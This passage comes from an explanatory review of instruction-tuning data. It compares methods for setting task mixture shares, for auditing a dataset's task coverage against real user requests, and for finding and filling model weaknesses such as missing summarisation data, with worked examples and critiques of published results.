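2. Choose one domain and change its amount to a third, a half, twice and three times the original, without changing the others. Tune a fresh copy of the model each time and record the losses.
3. Do the same for every other domain.
4. For each domain, find the values of the five constants that best fit its five recorded losses.
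5. Put the constants and the full training budget into the formula, and have a program search for the shares that give the lowest total loss.

Three domains require 13 short runs, and six require 25. In the example Li and colleagues describe in detail, each domain started with 660,000 tokens. To check the method, they trained models on 21 mixtures of three domains. Models trained with the calculated shares had, on average, only 0.66% higher perplexity than the best of the 21.

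The formula includes diminishing returns, which keep one domain from taking over the mixture. For general instruction following, the fitted β was 0.051, so doubling the data removes about 3.5% of the loss above *E*. The first tokens from a neglected domain usually reduce the total loss more than additional tokens from a well-covered one.

The formula is less convincing about transfer. Because step 2 never changes the amount of other data, *k* and α affect the fit only through one fixed quantity, and many pairs of values fit equally well. The published constants imply that 1.32 million tokens of math and code are worth only about 340 tokens of instruction-following data. The formula also treats all other data as interchangeable, so it can't represent one task helping the target while another harms it, as Siboni and Rostami found.

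Li and colleagues then recalculated the shares of six Tulu 3 skills. The table gives average scores on six measures: general exam questions, knowledge, math, code, exact instruction following and safety.

| Shares | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3's original shares | 50.1 | 61.1 | 64.4 |
| Equal tokens | 49.1 | 63.6 | 67.6 |
| Equal examples | 47.7 | 60.2 | 68.5 |
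| Calculated | 50.4 | 63.8 | 68.0 |

The calculated shares beat the original ones by 0.3 to 3.6 points. But a developer who tried the other three rows on each model and kept the best would have come within 0.3 points of the calculated shares on both Llama models and beaten them on Qwen. No simple rule was best for all three models.

The calculation gave more weight to exact instructions than Tulu 3 had. There weren't enough examples to fill that share, so the team repeated them. The two Llama models' IFEval scores then fell, from 54.5 to 48.2 for the smaller model and from 65.3 to 51.2 for the larger. Li and colleagues suspect that the models overfitted, learning the repeated examples too closely to do well on new ones. They suggest generating more examples instead.

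A lower predicted loss doesn't always lead to better benchmark scores. When Li and colleagues reweighted Orca, a collection whose domains are source datasets instead of skills, the loss on held-out examples did not predict benchmark scores. They attribute this to the difference between the held-out examples and the benchmarks. Liquid AI's *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar problem in designing small models for phones and laptops, where perplexity did not reliably predict performance on actual tasks.

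### Choosing tasks by similarity

SMART calculates shares without training a language model. A small text encoder turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and the average over a task's prompts represents the task. Let *s*ᵢⱼ be the similarity between two tasks, *V* the set of all tasks and *X* the tasks chosen so far. A program repeatedly adds the task that most increases

$$f(X) = \sum_{i\in V}\sum_{j\in X} s_{ij} \;-\; \lambda \sum_{i\in X}\sum_{j\in X} s_{ij}$$

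The first sum rewards tasks that resemble many others in the pool, and the second penalises tasks that resemble those already chosen. A task's share depends on how much it added to *f* when the program chose it. A second stage selects representative examples within each task.

Renduchintala and colleagues applied this to the 1,840 tasks in Flan 2022. The 128 tasks chosen first included summarisation, question answering and inference, while those chosen last mostly required the model to carry out the steps of a program. Summarisation ranks high only because it resembles much of the pool, so an unusual task that users need could rank near the bottom.

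*SMART* also reports that a few representative tasks can be enough when the number of training examples is limited. Trained on 200,000 examples from 16 tasks, Llama 2 7B reached about 97% of the score it got from all 17.6 million examples. The tests were MMLU and BBH, a set of difficult reasoning and language problems. Neither tests whether a model can write a good summary, so the result isn't evidence that a general assistant needs only 16 tasks.

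TaskMixPGM, from Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2026), in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, balances the same two considerations but measures similarity by how models behave. The team tuned a separate copy of Qwen2-7B on each of 309 tasks. To compare two tasks, they measured how well the copy tuned on one predicted the answers in the other, relative to the copy tuned on that other task. They averaged the results for the two directions to get an affinity *S*ᵢⱼ. The shares *p* are those that maximise

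$$\beta\sum_i p_i\sum_j S_{ij} \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\sum_j S_{ij}\,p_i\,p_j$$

A task gets more weight if it has high affinity with the rest of the pool, and near-duplicate tasks split their weight between them. The calculation adds a correction to the affinities because otherwise a single task would get all the weight.

Predictions from tuned models should be better evidence of transfer than similar wording in the prompts. But averaging the two directions of transfer for each pair of tasks hides any difference between them, and Siboni and Rostami found such a difference in about half of their pairs.

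The method can also leave gaps in coverage. Chanda and colleagues chose a setting that would keep about two thirds of the tasks, and 103 of the 309 received no examples. Their six benchmarks cover reasoning, knowledge, math and instruction following, so a model could score well on average and still do poorly on excluded tasks that users need.

### Protecting the weakest task

ADAPT adjusts the shares during training. At each step, it makes a trial update to the model using the current shares, then measures the new loss *v*ᵢ on validation examples from each task. It then changes the shares to reduce a smooth version of the largest loss:

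$$J = \tau\log\sum_i e^{v_i/\tau}$$

Kadasi and colleagues set τ to 0.3. At that value, if three tasks have losses of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, the task with the highest loss accounts for about 82% of the pressure to change the shares. A second term discourages concentrating the data on a few tasks.

A task may have a high loss because its examples are poor, as with XSum's unfaithful reference summaries, and not because it needs more data. A method that trains more on the tasks with the highest loss could then spend training time on those poor examples.

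ADAPT's shares stayed close to equal in the one run for which the paper gives a figure. Kadasi and colleagues summarise the spread as 1/Σ*p*ᵢ², which equals 20 when 20 tasks have equal shares. For Gemma-3-1B on the smallest budget, it was 19.7. The near-equal shares may explain why ADAPT's average scores were so close to those of the simple rules.

The paper reports a clearer benefit in training speed. ADAPT matched the best validation loss of ordinary tuning after 4% to 38% of the training tokens. The token count excludes the validation examples ADAPT processes at every step, so the saving in computing time would be smaller.

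### How much the automatic methods gain

The table compares each method with the better of the equal and proportional rules. For Li and colleagues, Tulu 3's original shares serve as the proportional rule. The gains are in points on each study's own average score, so they can be compared only roughly across studies.

| Method | What it aims for | Gain over the better simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Low predicted loss | −0.5 to +0.3 |
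| SMART | Representative tasks | Llama 2 7B: +1.4 to +2.9; Mistral 7B: −0.8 to +0.6; Falcon 7B: −0.4 to +6.3 |
| ADAPT | Low loss on the weakest task | Usually within 0.3 either way; ahead in 4 of 9 comparisons |
| TaskMixPGM | High affinity without duplication | Qwen2-7B and Llama 2 7B: +1.5 to +2.2; Qwen3.5-9B: +10.4 to +11.2 |

SMART's reported gains on Llama 2 are probably too high, because its developers chose the formulas for both stages by comparing that model's scores on the same two benchmarks. The smaller gains on Mistral may be closer to what another developer would get. When Chanda and colleagues ran SMART on Qwen3.5-9B, it scored about 5 to 9 points below both simple rules.

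TaskMixPGM has the best results here. It computed the shares once, from Qwen2-7B, and they also worked on the other two models. The study also tested proportional shares and a random draw from the pooled data. On average, both should give a task the same number of examples, so differences between their scores are probably due to chance. Those scores, each the mean of three runs, differed by up to 1.1 points on the older models and 2.5 on Qwen3.5-9B. TaskMixPGM's gains of 1.5 points on the older models are therefore only modest evidence, but its gains of more than 10 points on Qwen3.5-9B are hard to attribute to chance.

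Some of that large gain may come from avoiding damage to the model. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question, Qwen3.5-9B scored 55% to 57% after training on TaskMixPGM's mixtures, 24% to 41% after the simple rules, and under 13% after SMART's mixture. The last score is near the level of guessing, which suggests that the model had trouble answering in the required form, as happened with HaluEval after tuning on math alone.

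For most developers, a sensible start is to try both simple rules and keep the mixture that works better. An automatic method is worth the extra work if it beats that mixture on the developer's own tests.

### One stopping point for every task

How many times a model sees an example depends on both the dataset's share and the length of training. Developers usually train on every dataset for the same number of epochs, or passes through the data. *MSFT* (Koh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) lists OLMo 3, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5 as using two epochs for every dataset.

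Koh and colleagues tuned Qwen3 8B on ten equally sized datasets and tested it every quarter of an epoch. Accuracy peaked after 1.25 epochs on AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra problems, and after 2.75 epochs on SciQ, a set of science questions. A model trained for 2 epochs has already overfitted AQUA-RAT but could still improve on SciQ.

One solution is to record when each dataset peaks, then train again and drop each dataset at that point. But dropping a dataset changes how the model learns the others. In one test, removing the first dataset to peak moved the best stopping points of the other nine by an average of 0.91 epochs.

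The team's method, mSFT, therefore looks for the peaks again after each removal. It trains on all the active datasets for a set period and finds the one that peaked earliest. It then goes back to the model saved at that peak, drops that dataset and continues training on the rest. If no dataset has peaked by the end of the period, training continues.

Across six models, mSFT averaged 63.7% on the ten tasks, compared with 61.9% for ordinary tuning. The simpler method of dropping datasets at their original peaks reached 63.4%, so most of the gain came from giving each dataset its own stopping point. On the largest model, Qwen3 8B, the gain was only 0.6 points. The team also reports each method's best score on the validation questions. mSFT used the same questions to decide what to drop, which probably favours it somewhat.

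All ten tasks have short answers that a program can mark. This method would be harder to apply to summaries, because the developer would need a score that shows when the summaries stop improving, and ROUGE partly measures style.

### Tasks missing from the pool or the tests

Calculated shares can raise the scores a developer measures while lowering others. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAUSALMIX*, trained 512 small models on different mixtures of Tulu 3 data and used the results to choose shares that should raise scores on a set of development benchmarks. They then tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 800,000 examples. The chosen mixture averaged 62.3 on the development benchmarks, compared with 60.0 for equal shares. On benchmarks not used in the choice, it averaged 48.0, compared with 49.6 for equal shares, which scored higher there than any of the seven other mixtures tested.

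Li and colleagues' method and ADAPT have a related weakness, because their validation examples normally cover the same tasks as the training pool. If the pool has no summaries, the validation set won't have any either, and the loss can't show that they are missing. SMART and TaskMixPGM set shares without validation tasks, but they can only compare tasks already in the pool. Every method in this section gives a task with no examples a share of zero.

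A task with few examples can also go unnoticed inside a broad category. Suppose summaries make up 2% of a "general" category that is 10% of the mixture. Doubling the category's share raises summaries from 0.2% to 0.4% of the mixture, but it also doubles the share of every other task in the category. To set the share of summaries separately, the developer has to split them from the rest and, for methods that use validation loss, hold some out for validation.

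A task needs enough distinct examples to fill its share of the data. If a pool contains 500 summaries and the developer allots summaries 5% of a million training examples, each summary will appear about 100 times.

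## How can one check which tasks a dataset covers?

A developer can look for missing tasks by auditing the data before training. The developer sorts both the training examples and the requests the model will face by task, then looks for tasks that are common in the requests but rare in the data. An audit costs much less than a training run, but finding out how much a gap would harm the model still requires training.

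### What to compare the data with

Many audits start from a taxonomy, a fixed list of task categories. The largest studies of chatbot use include such lists, but their categories make summarisation hard to measure. OpenAI's list has 24 categories. One of them, according to *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), is "Argument or Summary Generation", so a summary of a report falls in the same category as an argument for a debate. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that this category, editing and translation together make up two thirds of all writing messages, but even a separate figure for the category would combine summaries with arguments. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from five chatbots, uses seven broad categories and has none for summaries.

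Other companies classify conversations by the work they help with. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) describes how Anthropic matched about a million conversations, and Microsoft about 200,000, to tasks and activities in O*NET, a database of American occupations. In such a scheme, a summary of a contract may count only as legal work, not as summarization.

A category can also be too broad to show what people in one place need. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 paid participants in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They sorted the conversations into OpenAI's categories, then used a program to group them by similarity without preset categories. The program separated out uses that OpenAI's categories had merged into general ones, such as translation between Urdu and English in Pakistan. An auditor who checked a dataset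 only for "translation" would not learn whether it contains any Urdu. The participants all did small paid jobs online, so they don't represent their countries, but the problem with broad categories would arise with any sample.

Developers can use a log of real requests to choose task categories that suit their own product. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built one public log, *WildChat*, by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for permission to publish the conversations, and collected about a million. The log can also help find gaps in language and message length. Only 53% of its turns are in English, compared with 95% of Tulu 3's examples. Its average user message has 296 tokens, while the average in Alpaca is 20, which leaves little room for a document to summarise.

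Chat logs need cleaning before anyone counts the tasks in them. *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024) reports that more than half of 15,000 WildChat conversations labelled as German start with the same request for ten keywords. A few people or programs probably sent most of these. An auditor can remove near-duplicates or limit the number of requests from each user, as OpenAI did with its own log.

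The choice of log also affects the result. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained a classifier to tell which of two public logs a conversation came from. Its input was only the user's messages, without obvious markers such as the placeholders that replace names. For WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from a site where people try out and compare chatbots, it was right 78.7% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy fell only to 74.9% when they selected conversations so that the two logs matched in purpose, topic, type of follow-up and length, so the logs must differ in ways that a table of task shares can't show. A mixture that seems complete when compared with one log could therefore seem incomplete when compared with another. For developers with their own users, even a small log of those users' requests is probably a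 better guide than a large public one.

A developer with no users yet can write down a goal, such as summarising legislation without leaving out the sums of money, and check whether the data covers each part of that goal.

### An invented example

Suppose a company is building an assistant for office work. It draws 500 requests at random from its log and 1,000 examples from its mixture of 200,000. Two employees sort both samples by the same written rules, with these results:

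| Kind of task | Requests | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| All summaries | 40 (8.0%) | 12 (1.2%) |
| Summaries of meeting transcripts | 18 (3.6%) | 0 |
| Summaries of reports over 3,000 words | 12 (2.4%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Summaries of short articles and emails | 10 (2.0%) | 11 (1.1%) |

Summarisation's share of the examples is about a seventh of its share of the requests. This difference is too large to be explained by sampling chance, since the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 6% to 11% for the requests and 0.7% to 2.1% for the examples.

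The breakdown by type of document is more useful than the total. Short articles and emails are about half as common in the data as in the log, which may not matter. The sample contains no meeting transcripts, although they are the documents people most often want summarised. But a sample of 1,000 with none is consistent with a true share of up to about 0.3%, or 600 examples in the full mixture, so the company should search the rest of the data for words such as "transcript" and "minutes" before concluding that there are no transcripts.

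The two columns don't have to match. A share of 1.2% is still about 2,400 summaries, which may be plenty if the base model can already do the task. Other tasks may need a larger share of the dataset than of the requests, because they are hard to learn or because mistakes have serious consequences. A low figure is a reason to look at a task more closely, and perhaps to run the small tuning experiment described earlier for meeting summaries.

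Two people can sort 1,500 items in a few days, but not 200,000. Researchers have tried several ways of automating the work.

### Counting verbs and nouns

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, had GPT-3 write 52,445 instructions, starting from 175 that people had written. To see what kinds of task these covered, they used a grammar parser to find each instruction's main verb and the noun that is its direct object. For "Summarise this notice in one sentence", the pair is "summarise" and "notice". They charted the 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common nouns.

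The chart covers only 14% of the instructions. The program could extract a verb and object from barely half of them, 26,559. Köksal and colleagues used a slightly looser pattern on LongForm, and it fitted 8,872 of 15,000 instructions. Questions usually don't fit, so "What are the main points of this article?" wouldn't count as a request for a summary. Summary requests that do fit may be split among pairs such as "summarise article", "write summary" and "condense report". A plain word search would probably work better for finding one known task.

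The pairs also don't describe the text that comes with an instruction. In the *Self-Instruct* data, 44% of the examples have no such text, and in the others it averages 12.7 words. An example that asks for a summary of a 12-word text is mainly practice at rewording a sentence. The pairs don't show the quality of the examples either. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that only 58% had an acceptable output.

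Even so, the charts remain popular as evidence of variety. *SeRL* (2025) includes one for a set of synthetic math problems.

### Tagging each request

A language model can recognise a request for a summary however the user words it. Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *#InsTag*, had ChatGPT label the requests in many public tuning datasets. They gave it no list of tags to choose from, and it came up with more than 100,000. Many of these were variants of one another, so the researchers reduced them in four steps:

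1. They dropped every tag that appeared fewer than 20 times, leaving 8,541.
2. They merged tags that differed only in capitals, punctuation or word endings, leaving 7,157.
3. They merged tags with similar meanings, leaving 6,587.
4. They combined tags that nearly always appeared together, such as "mathematics" and "math problem".

Because these steps delete rare tags before merging similar ones, they can hide tasks with few examples. Suppose 15 requests have the tag "meeting summary", 15 have "summary of meeting" and 15 have "meeting recap". The first step deletes all three tags, although merging them first would have produced one tag with 45 requests. A cut-off is a reasonable way to remove noise, but a coverage audit should apply it after merging, and someone should read through the tags that fall below it.

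Lu and colleagues had GPT-4 check the tags that ChatGPT had assigned to 2,000 requests. GPT-4 found no wrong tags on 96.1% of the requests, and human reviewers of a small subset found no errors either. This check can detect wrong tags but not missing ones, so the score could have been just as high if ChatGPT had overlooked half of the requests for summaries. The researchers acknowledge that ChatGPT may not have found every tag that applied.

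An auditor can estimate how many examples the tags miss by running the tagger on examples that people have already sorted. In the invented case, the employees found 52 summaries by hand across the two samples. Suppose the tagger recognises 39 of them, or 75%. Suppose it also labels 2,000 of the full 200,000 examples as summaries, and spot checks find that 95% of those labels are right. The estimated number of summaries is then

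$$\frac{2{,}000 \times 0.95}{0.75} \approx 2{,}530$$

or about 1.3% of the mixture, close to the employees' figure of 1.2%.

Some evidence suggests that covering more tags produces a better model. Lu and colleagues drew sets of 6,000 examples with the same average number of tags per request but different shares of the full tag list. Models tuned on sets with more of the tags generally scored higher on MT-Bench, though scores were about level between 50% and 90% coverage. They suggest that tags may differ in importance because some overlap in meaning. Losing one of several programming tags, for example, may do little harm. MT-Bench tests eight kinds of task, and summarisation isn't one of them, so a set could lose its summaries without much effect on the score.

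Tagging every example in a very large dataset is expensive. *FineInstructions* (2026), which generated about 1.08 billion synthetic instructions from 4.3 million templates, used a language model to classify the templates instead. Templates derived from two collections of questions, GooAQ and Reddit QA, produced about 77% of the instructions, even though no single template produced more than 0.09%, so counting distinct templates is a poor substitute for counting tasks.

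### Using the records of each dataset

Dataset builders usually record what a dataset is for, so an auditor can learn a lot without reading the examples. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced 1,858 datasets from 44 popular collections back to their sources and recorded each one's licence, creators, languages, text lengths and tasks. Question answering accounted for 36.0% of the datasets, text classification for 29.9% and summarisation (including a few text-simplification datasets) for 6.3%.

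These are shares of datasets, so they have the same weakness as the figure for FLAN. The records list Dolly as seven datasets totaling 15,000 examples, and UltraChat as one dataset with almost 1.5 million. Counting datasets gives Dolly seven times the weight of UltraChat, although Dolly has about 1% as many examples.

Comparing recorded text lengths is an easy way to find tasks that are present only in a narrow form. For example, BookSum, a set of book summaries, and a collection from OpenAI both count as summarisation, but inputs average about 14,000 characters in BookSum and about 1,000 in the OpenAI collection.

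A company that removes datasets with restrictive licences should count its tasks again afterwards, because the removal can create gaps that weren't there during an earlier audit. Datasets that forbid commercial use cover an average of 3.4 tasks each, compared with 1.7 for those that allow it. Restrictive licences are especially common for brainstorming, explanation and creative writing, partly because Mahari and colleagues treated data generated by OpenAI's models as non-commercial.

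### Measuring variety without categories

Some measures do without categories and calculate how much the examples differ. They use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model produces for each text, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning*, compared 11 existing measures of variety and proposed a new one called NovelSum. It gives each example a novelty score and adds the scores up. The novelty of example *x*ᵢ is

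$$v(x_i)=\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{1}{\pi_i(j)}\;\sigma(x_j)^{0.5}\;d(x_i,x_j)$$

Here *d* is the distance between two embeddings, and π is the other example's rank by distance, starting at 1 for the nearest, so close neighbours count most. The factor σ is larger in crowded regions such as math and code. Yang and colleagues argue that a model can still learn different things from similar-looking examples in these regions.

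Without σ, an example with three neighbours at distances of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.8 has a novelty of 0.1 + 0.4/2 + 0.8/3, or about 0.57. If the nearest neighbour were an exact copy, at distance 0, novelty would fall by 18%, to 0.47. A plain sum of the distances would fall by only 8%, from 1.3 to 1.2, so it is worse at detecting duplicates.

Yang and colleagues tuned a separate copy of LLaMA-3-8B on each of 53 datasets of 10,000 examples. NovelSum had a correlation of 0.97 with the models' scores on two chatbot benchmarks, compared with 0.86 for the best older measure. For Qwen2.5-7B, with 25 datasets, NovelSum's correlation was 0.90. These correlations are strong, but the researchers had filled some of the datasets with duplicates, and such extreme cases make a high correlation easier to reach.

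A single score can't identify a missing task, however. Dolly had the lowest NovelSum score of the ordinary datasets in the study, even though one of its eight categories is summarisation. Replacing all the summaries in a mixture with equally varied examples of other tasks could also leave the score unchanged. The embeddings cover at most 256 tokens of each example, so if a request starts with a long report and ends with "summarise this", the embedding probably reflects the opening of the report and not the instruction.

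To measure how well one dataset covers another, Zhao and colleagues tuned Llama 2 7B on the opening user messages in the first and measured its loss on the opening user messages in the second. A low loss suggests that the first dataset contains messages like those in the second. Excluding models tuned on the dataset being tested, the model tuned on WildChat had the lowest loss on two other datasets and close to the lowest on two more.

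This method at least compares the data with a particular set of requests, but an average loss can also hide a task that the data barely covers. If 1% of the requests are for summaries, doubling the loss on those requests would raise the average by only about 1%. An auditor would need to sort the requests by kind and calculate the loss for each kind separately.

### GoalCover

In April 2026, researchers at Microsoft proposed a method called GoalCover, which measures coverage separately for each thing a developer wants a model to do. *Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* describes four stages:

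1. The developer states a goal. A language model asks questions about it, such as which specialties a medical assistant should cover, and uses the answers to split the goal into subgoals that one can assess separately.
2. A language model scores how well each training example supports each subgoal, from 0 for irrelevant or counterproductive to 1 for a direct demonstration. The instructions define six points on this scale, and the model explains each score in writing.
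3. A program averages the scores for each subgoal. If an average falls below a chosen threshold, a language model reads the explanations for the low scores and lists what the examples lack.
4. The system recommends remedies, which may include synthetic examples written for the weak subgoal.

In one test, the researchers used 5,000 examples from BillSum, a dataset of US Congressional bills and their summaries. The goal was to write accurate summaries that preserve details such as sums of money and specialised terms. The table gives the average scores for three subgoals, first for all the examples and then after the researchers removed bills on certain subjects.

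| Subgoal | All examples | Without financial bills | Without health bills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise legislation | 0.769 | 0.767 | 0.768 |
| Preserve sums of money | 0.577 | 0.400 | 0.577 |
| Use healthcare terms | 0.232 | 0.281 | 0.022 |

The three scores for the full set average 0.53. A developer who saw only that figure might think the data is adequate and miss the low healthcare score.

The subgoal averages can mislead in a similar way, because they combine the number of relevant examples with their quality. A score of 0.232 could mean that 1,160 of the 5,000 examples are perfect and the rest irrelevant, or that all 5,000 are poor. In the first case, the developer may already have enough examples. Reporting how many examples score at least 0.8 on each subgoal would distinguish the two cases. The threshold for adequate coverage should also depend on the subgoal, since a subject that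 comes up in a tenth of requests doesn't need support from most of the data.

The method is practical only for fairly small datasets because it requires one language model call for each example and subgoal. Checking ten subgoals across Tulu 3's 939,344 prompts would take more than nine million calls. For a general mixture, a developer would have to score a random sample, in which a rare task may hardly appear.

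### Removing a subject on purpose

The removals in the table tested whether the scores detect a known gap. The researchers removed examples that contained certain words, such as "hospital" and "medicare" for health bills, and scored the remaining examples again. They did this for two subjects each in law, medicine and programming. Each time, the score for the targeted subgoal fell by a larger percentage than the scores for the other two.

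*Diagnosing Capability Gaps in Fine-Tuning Data* reports an average fall of 25.6% for targeted subgoals and 2.1% for the others. The first figure appears to be an error, because the six targeted falls in the paper's results average 31.9%, which makes the contrast with the other subgoals stronger. The six falls range from 9% to 91%, so neither 25.6% nor 31.9% describes a typical case well.

Scores fell most when the most data was removed. Removing financial bills left 25.4% of the legal examples, and removing health bills left 47.0%. In medicine and programming, the researchers removed less than a tenth of the data each time, and the targeted scores, already below 0.15, fell by less than 0.02. The 26% fall for cardiology, for instance, was from 0.068 to 0.050. The researchers advise against reading much into any single medical result.

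The test is good evidence that a language model can recognise when a subject has become rarer. But counting the same words would have found the same gaps, and the researchers didn't compare GoalCover with any method that simple. A harder test would remove only the examples whose summaries include amounts of money, and keep those where the bill mentions money but the summary leaves the amounts out. Word counts on the bills would then look normal, but a model trained on the remaining examples would learn to omit the amounts.

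A more important limitation is that the researchers trained no models on the reduced datasets. The falls of 31% and 91% are changes in scores given to the data, so they don't show how much worse a model would summarise financial or health bills. To find out, one could tune two copies of a model, the first on a random half of the BillSum examples and the second on an equal number that include no health bills, then have readers compare their summaries of new health bills.

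### Choosing data for financial summaries

In a separate experiment, the researchers did train models to write financial summaries of government reports. They used GoalCover's scores to filter the original training set and to guide how synthetic examples were written. They then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B on different combinations of this data, with GPT-5 scoring the summaries out of 5. The table gives the average scores on new reports.

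| Training data | Examples | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.21 |
| Original | 9,216 | 3.77 |
| Filtered | 4,375 | 4.12 |
| Synthetic | 2,209 | 4.02 |
| Original and synthetic | 11,425 | 3.92 |
| Filtered and synthetic | 6,584 | 4.20 |

The filtered data did better than the original with fewer than half as many examples, which suggests that GoalCover's scores can identify the more useful examples for a task. The filtered data also did better on each of the ten overlapping kinds of report tested, such as government budget updates and very long documents.

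But filtering for relevance can't fill a gap in a dataset, because it only removes examples. Suppose 100 of 1,000 examples fully support a subgoal and the rest don't support it at all, for an average score of 0.1. Discarding 500 irrelevant examples raises the average to 0.2, but the model still has the same 100 relevant examples to learn from.

The synthetic data are a better test of whether filling gaps helps. Adding them to the original data raised the score by 0.15, and adding them to the filtered data raised it by 0.08. The researchers didn't try synthetic examples written without GoalCover's recommendations, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from targeting weak subgoals.

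The results for the ten kinds of report also cast doubt on the smaller gain, the 0.08 from adding synthetic examples to the filtered data. Although the combined data scored higher overall, the filtered data alone scored higher on six kinds, tied on three and scored lower on one. The filtered data also scored at least 4.206 on every kind of report, yet only 4.12 overall. Reports that belong to several kinds, or to none, could produce such a pattern, but the paper doesn't explain it. With a single score for each combination and no repeated runs, the 0.08 difference is weak evidence that the synthetic examples improved on filtering alone.

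Two features of the experiment limit what it can show about instruction tuning. The model practised on its own summaries, so the results mainly concern which reports to include, and the quality of the reference summaries matters much less. The judge's score was also the model's training reward, so human readers might have ranked the summaries differently.

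## How can gaps be found from a model's failures, and then filled?

An audit of the training data can show that a task is rare, but not whether the model does it badly. A developer can also test the trained model, find the kinds of request it fails on, and collect or write training examples of them. This only works if the tests include the weak task and the new examples are good, and researchers have found problems with both.

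### Sorting a benchmark's questions by skill

A benchmark score averages over many skills. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of the questions about combinations and arrangements right, but only 49.1% of those that apply trigonometry to geometry. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, find such weak spots by sorting a benchmark's questions into a tree:

1. A language model reads each question with its answer and writes a short phrase naming the skill it requires, without the question's details.
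2. An embedding model turns each phrase into a list of numbers.
3. A program splits the questions into two to ten groups with similar numbers, choosing the number of groups that separates them most clearly. It then splits each group in the same way.
4. Starting from the single questions, a language model describes each group by summarising the descriptions of the smaller groups inside it.

The developer then sets a threshold, such as 60% correct. For each branch, a statistical test checks whether the model's accuracy is further below the threshold than chance would explain. The program reports a branch as weak if this is true of the branch and of every sub-branch with at least 20 questions. Otherwise it looks further down the tree.

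Suppose a model writes acceptable summaries of 32 out of 40 emails and 14 out of 40 meeting transcripts. Its success rate on all 80 is 57.5%, too close to 60% to count as weak. Its success rate on transcripts alone is 35%, so the program would report the transcript branch as weak.

Small branches are hard to judge. With a threshold of 60%, a branch of five questions counts as weak only if the model gets all five wrong. The program also tests many branches, so it can label some as weak by chance. If the model's true accuracy were exactly 60% on each of 100 branches, this would happen to up to about five of them. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for this and suggest choosing a stricter threshold instead.

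EvalTree tested whether the weak branches were useful by having a language model write new training questions and answers for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In one version, each question targeted a weakness that EvalTree had found. In another, the generator worked from a general description of what MATH tests. With the same amount of data, the targeted version improved accuracy on new MATH questions 2.5 times as much as the general one, and slightly more than training on questions taken directly from the benchmark. Targeted data also gave the largest gain for another model on DS-1000, a test of data-science programming.

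GoalCover's experiment on financial summaries lacked this comparison with untargeted synthetic data. The comparison is good evidence that knowing the weakness helps, at least for tasks whose answers a program can check. In both versions, the generator saw five real benchmark questions each time it wrote a new one, so the gains may be smaller on questions that look less like the benchmark.

### Tracing a weakness to the data

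Once a developer has found a weakness, the next step is to find out which training examples affect it. Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, estimate this from gradients. An example's gradient is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, showing how a small change in that parameter would change the loss on the example. If the model takes one training step on example *z*, the loss on a target example *z*′ changes by approximately

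$$\ell(z';\theta_{t+1})-\ell(z';\theta_t)\approx-\eta\;\nabla\ell(z;\theta_t)\cdot\nabla\ell(z';\theta_t)$$

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Imagine a model with two parameters, a target gradient of (3, 4) and a training example with a gradient of (4, 3). The product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24, so with a learning rate of 0.01, the step lowers the target's loss by about 0.24.

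Ranking examples by this product favours short answers, because their gradients tend to be larger. Xia and colleagues found that this bias made the trained model worse, so they compare only the directions of the gradients, using their cosine. Changing the training gradient in the example above to (8, 6) would double the product but leave the cosine at 0.96.

The full method works as follows:

1. Train the model briefly on a random 5% of the pool, saving a copy after each of four passes.
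2. For every example in the pool, calculate the update it would cause in each saved copy and compress it to 8,192 numbers.
3. Collect a few examples of the target task and calculate their average gradient in each copy.
4. Score each training example by the cosine between its update and the target gradient, added up over the four copies and weighted by the learning rate.
5. Train a fresh model on the 5% of examples with the highest scores.

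The pool contained about 270,000 examples, including data from Dolly and FLAN's successor. The table shows results on MMLU, BBH and TyDiQA, a test in which models answer questions using passages in nine languages.

| Model and training data | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| Llama 2 7B, 5% chosen by LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| Llama 2 7B, all the data | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |
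| Mistral 7B, random 5% | 60.0 | 56.9 | 54.5 |
| Mistral 7B, 5% chosen by LESS | 61.8 | 60.3 | 56.0 |
| Mistral 7B, all the data | 60.4 | 57.7 | 53.0 |

Across three models, LESS beat random selection in all nine comparisons and training on the full dataset in five. It also found examples that word matching missed. Given a Bengali question about a passage, a word-matching method chose Bengali examples of other tasks, such as filling in missing words, while LESS chose an English example of answering a question from a passage.

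The method is less useful for finding a gap. If a developer supplies five good meeting summaries as the target and the pool contains no meeting transcripts, LESS will still rank all 270,000 examples and return the top 13,500, which might be article summaries and questions about conversations. These may help, since Xia and colleagues' pool had no obvious match for any of their three tests either. But LESS scores only examples in the pool, so the ranking doesn't show that the best examples are missing. Low scores throughout the pool might signal a gap, but the paper gives no cut-off for a low score.

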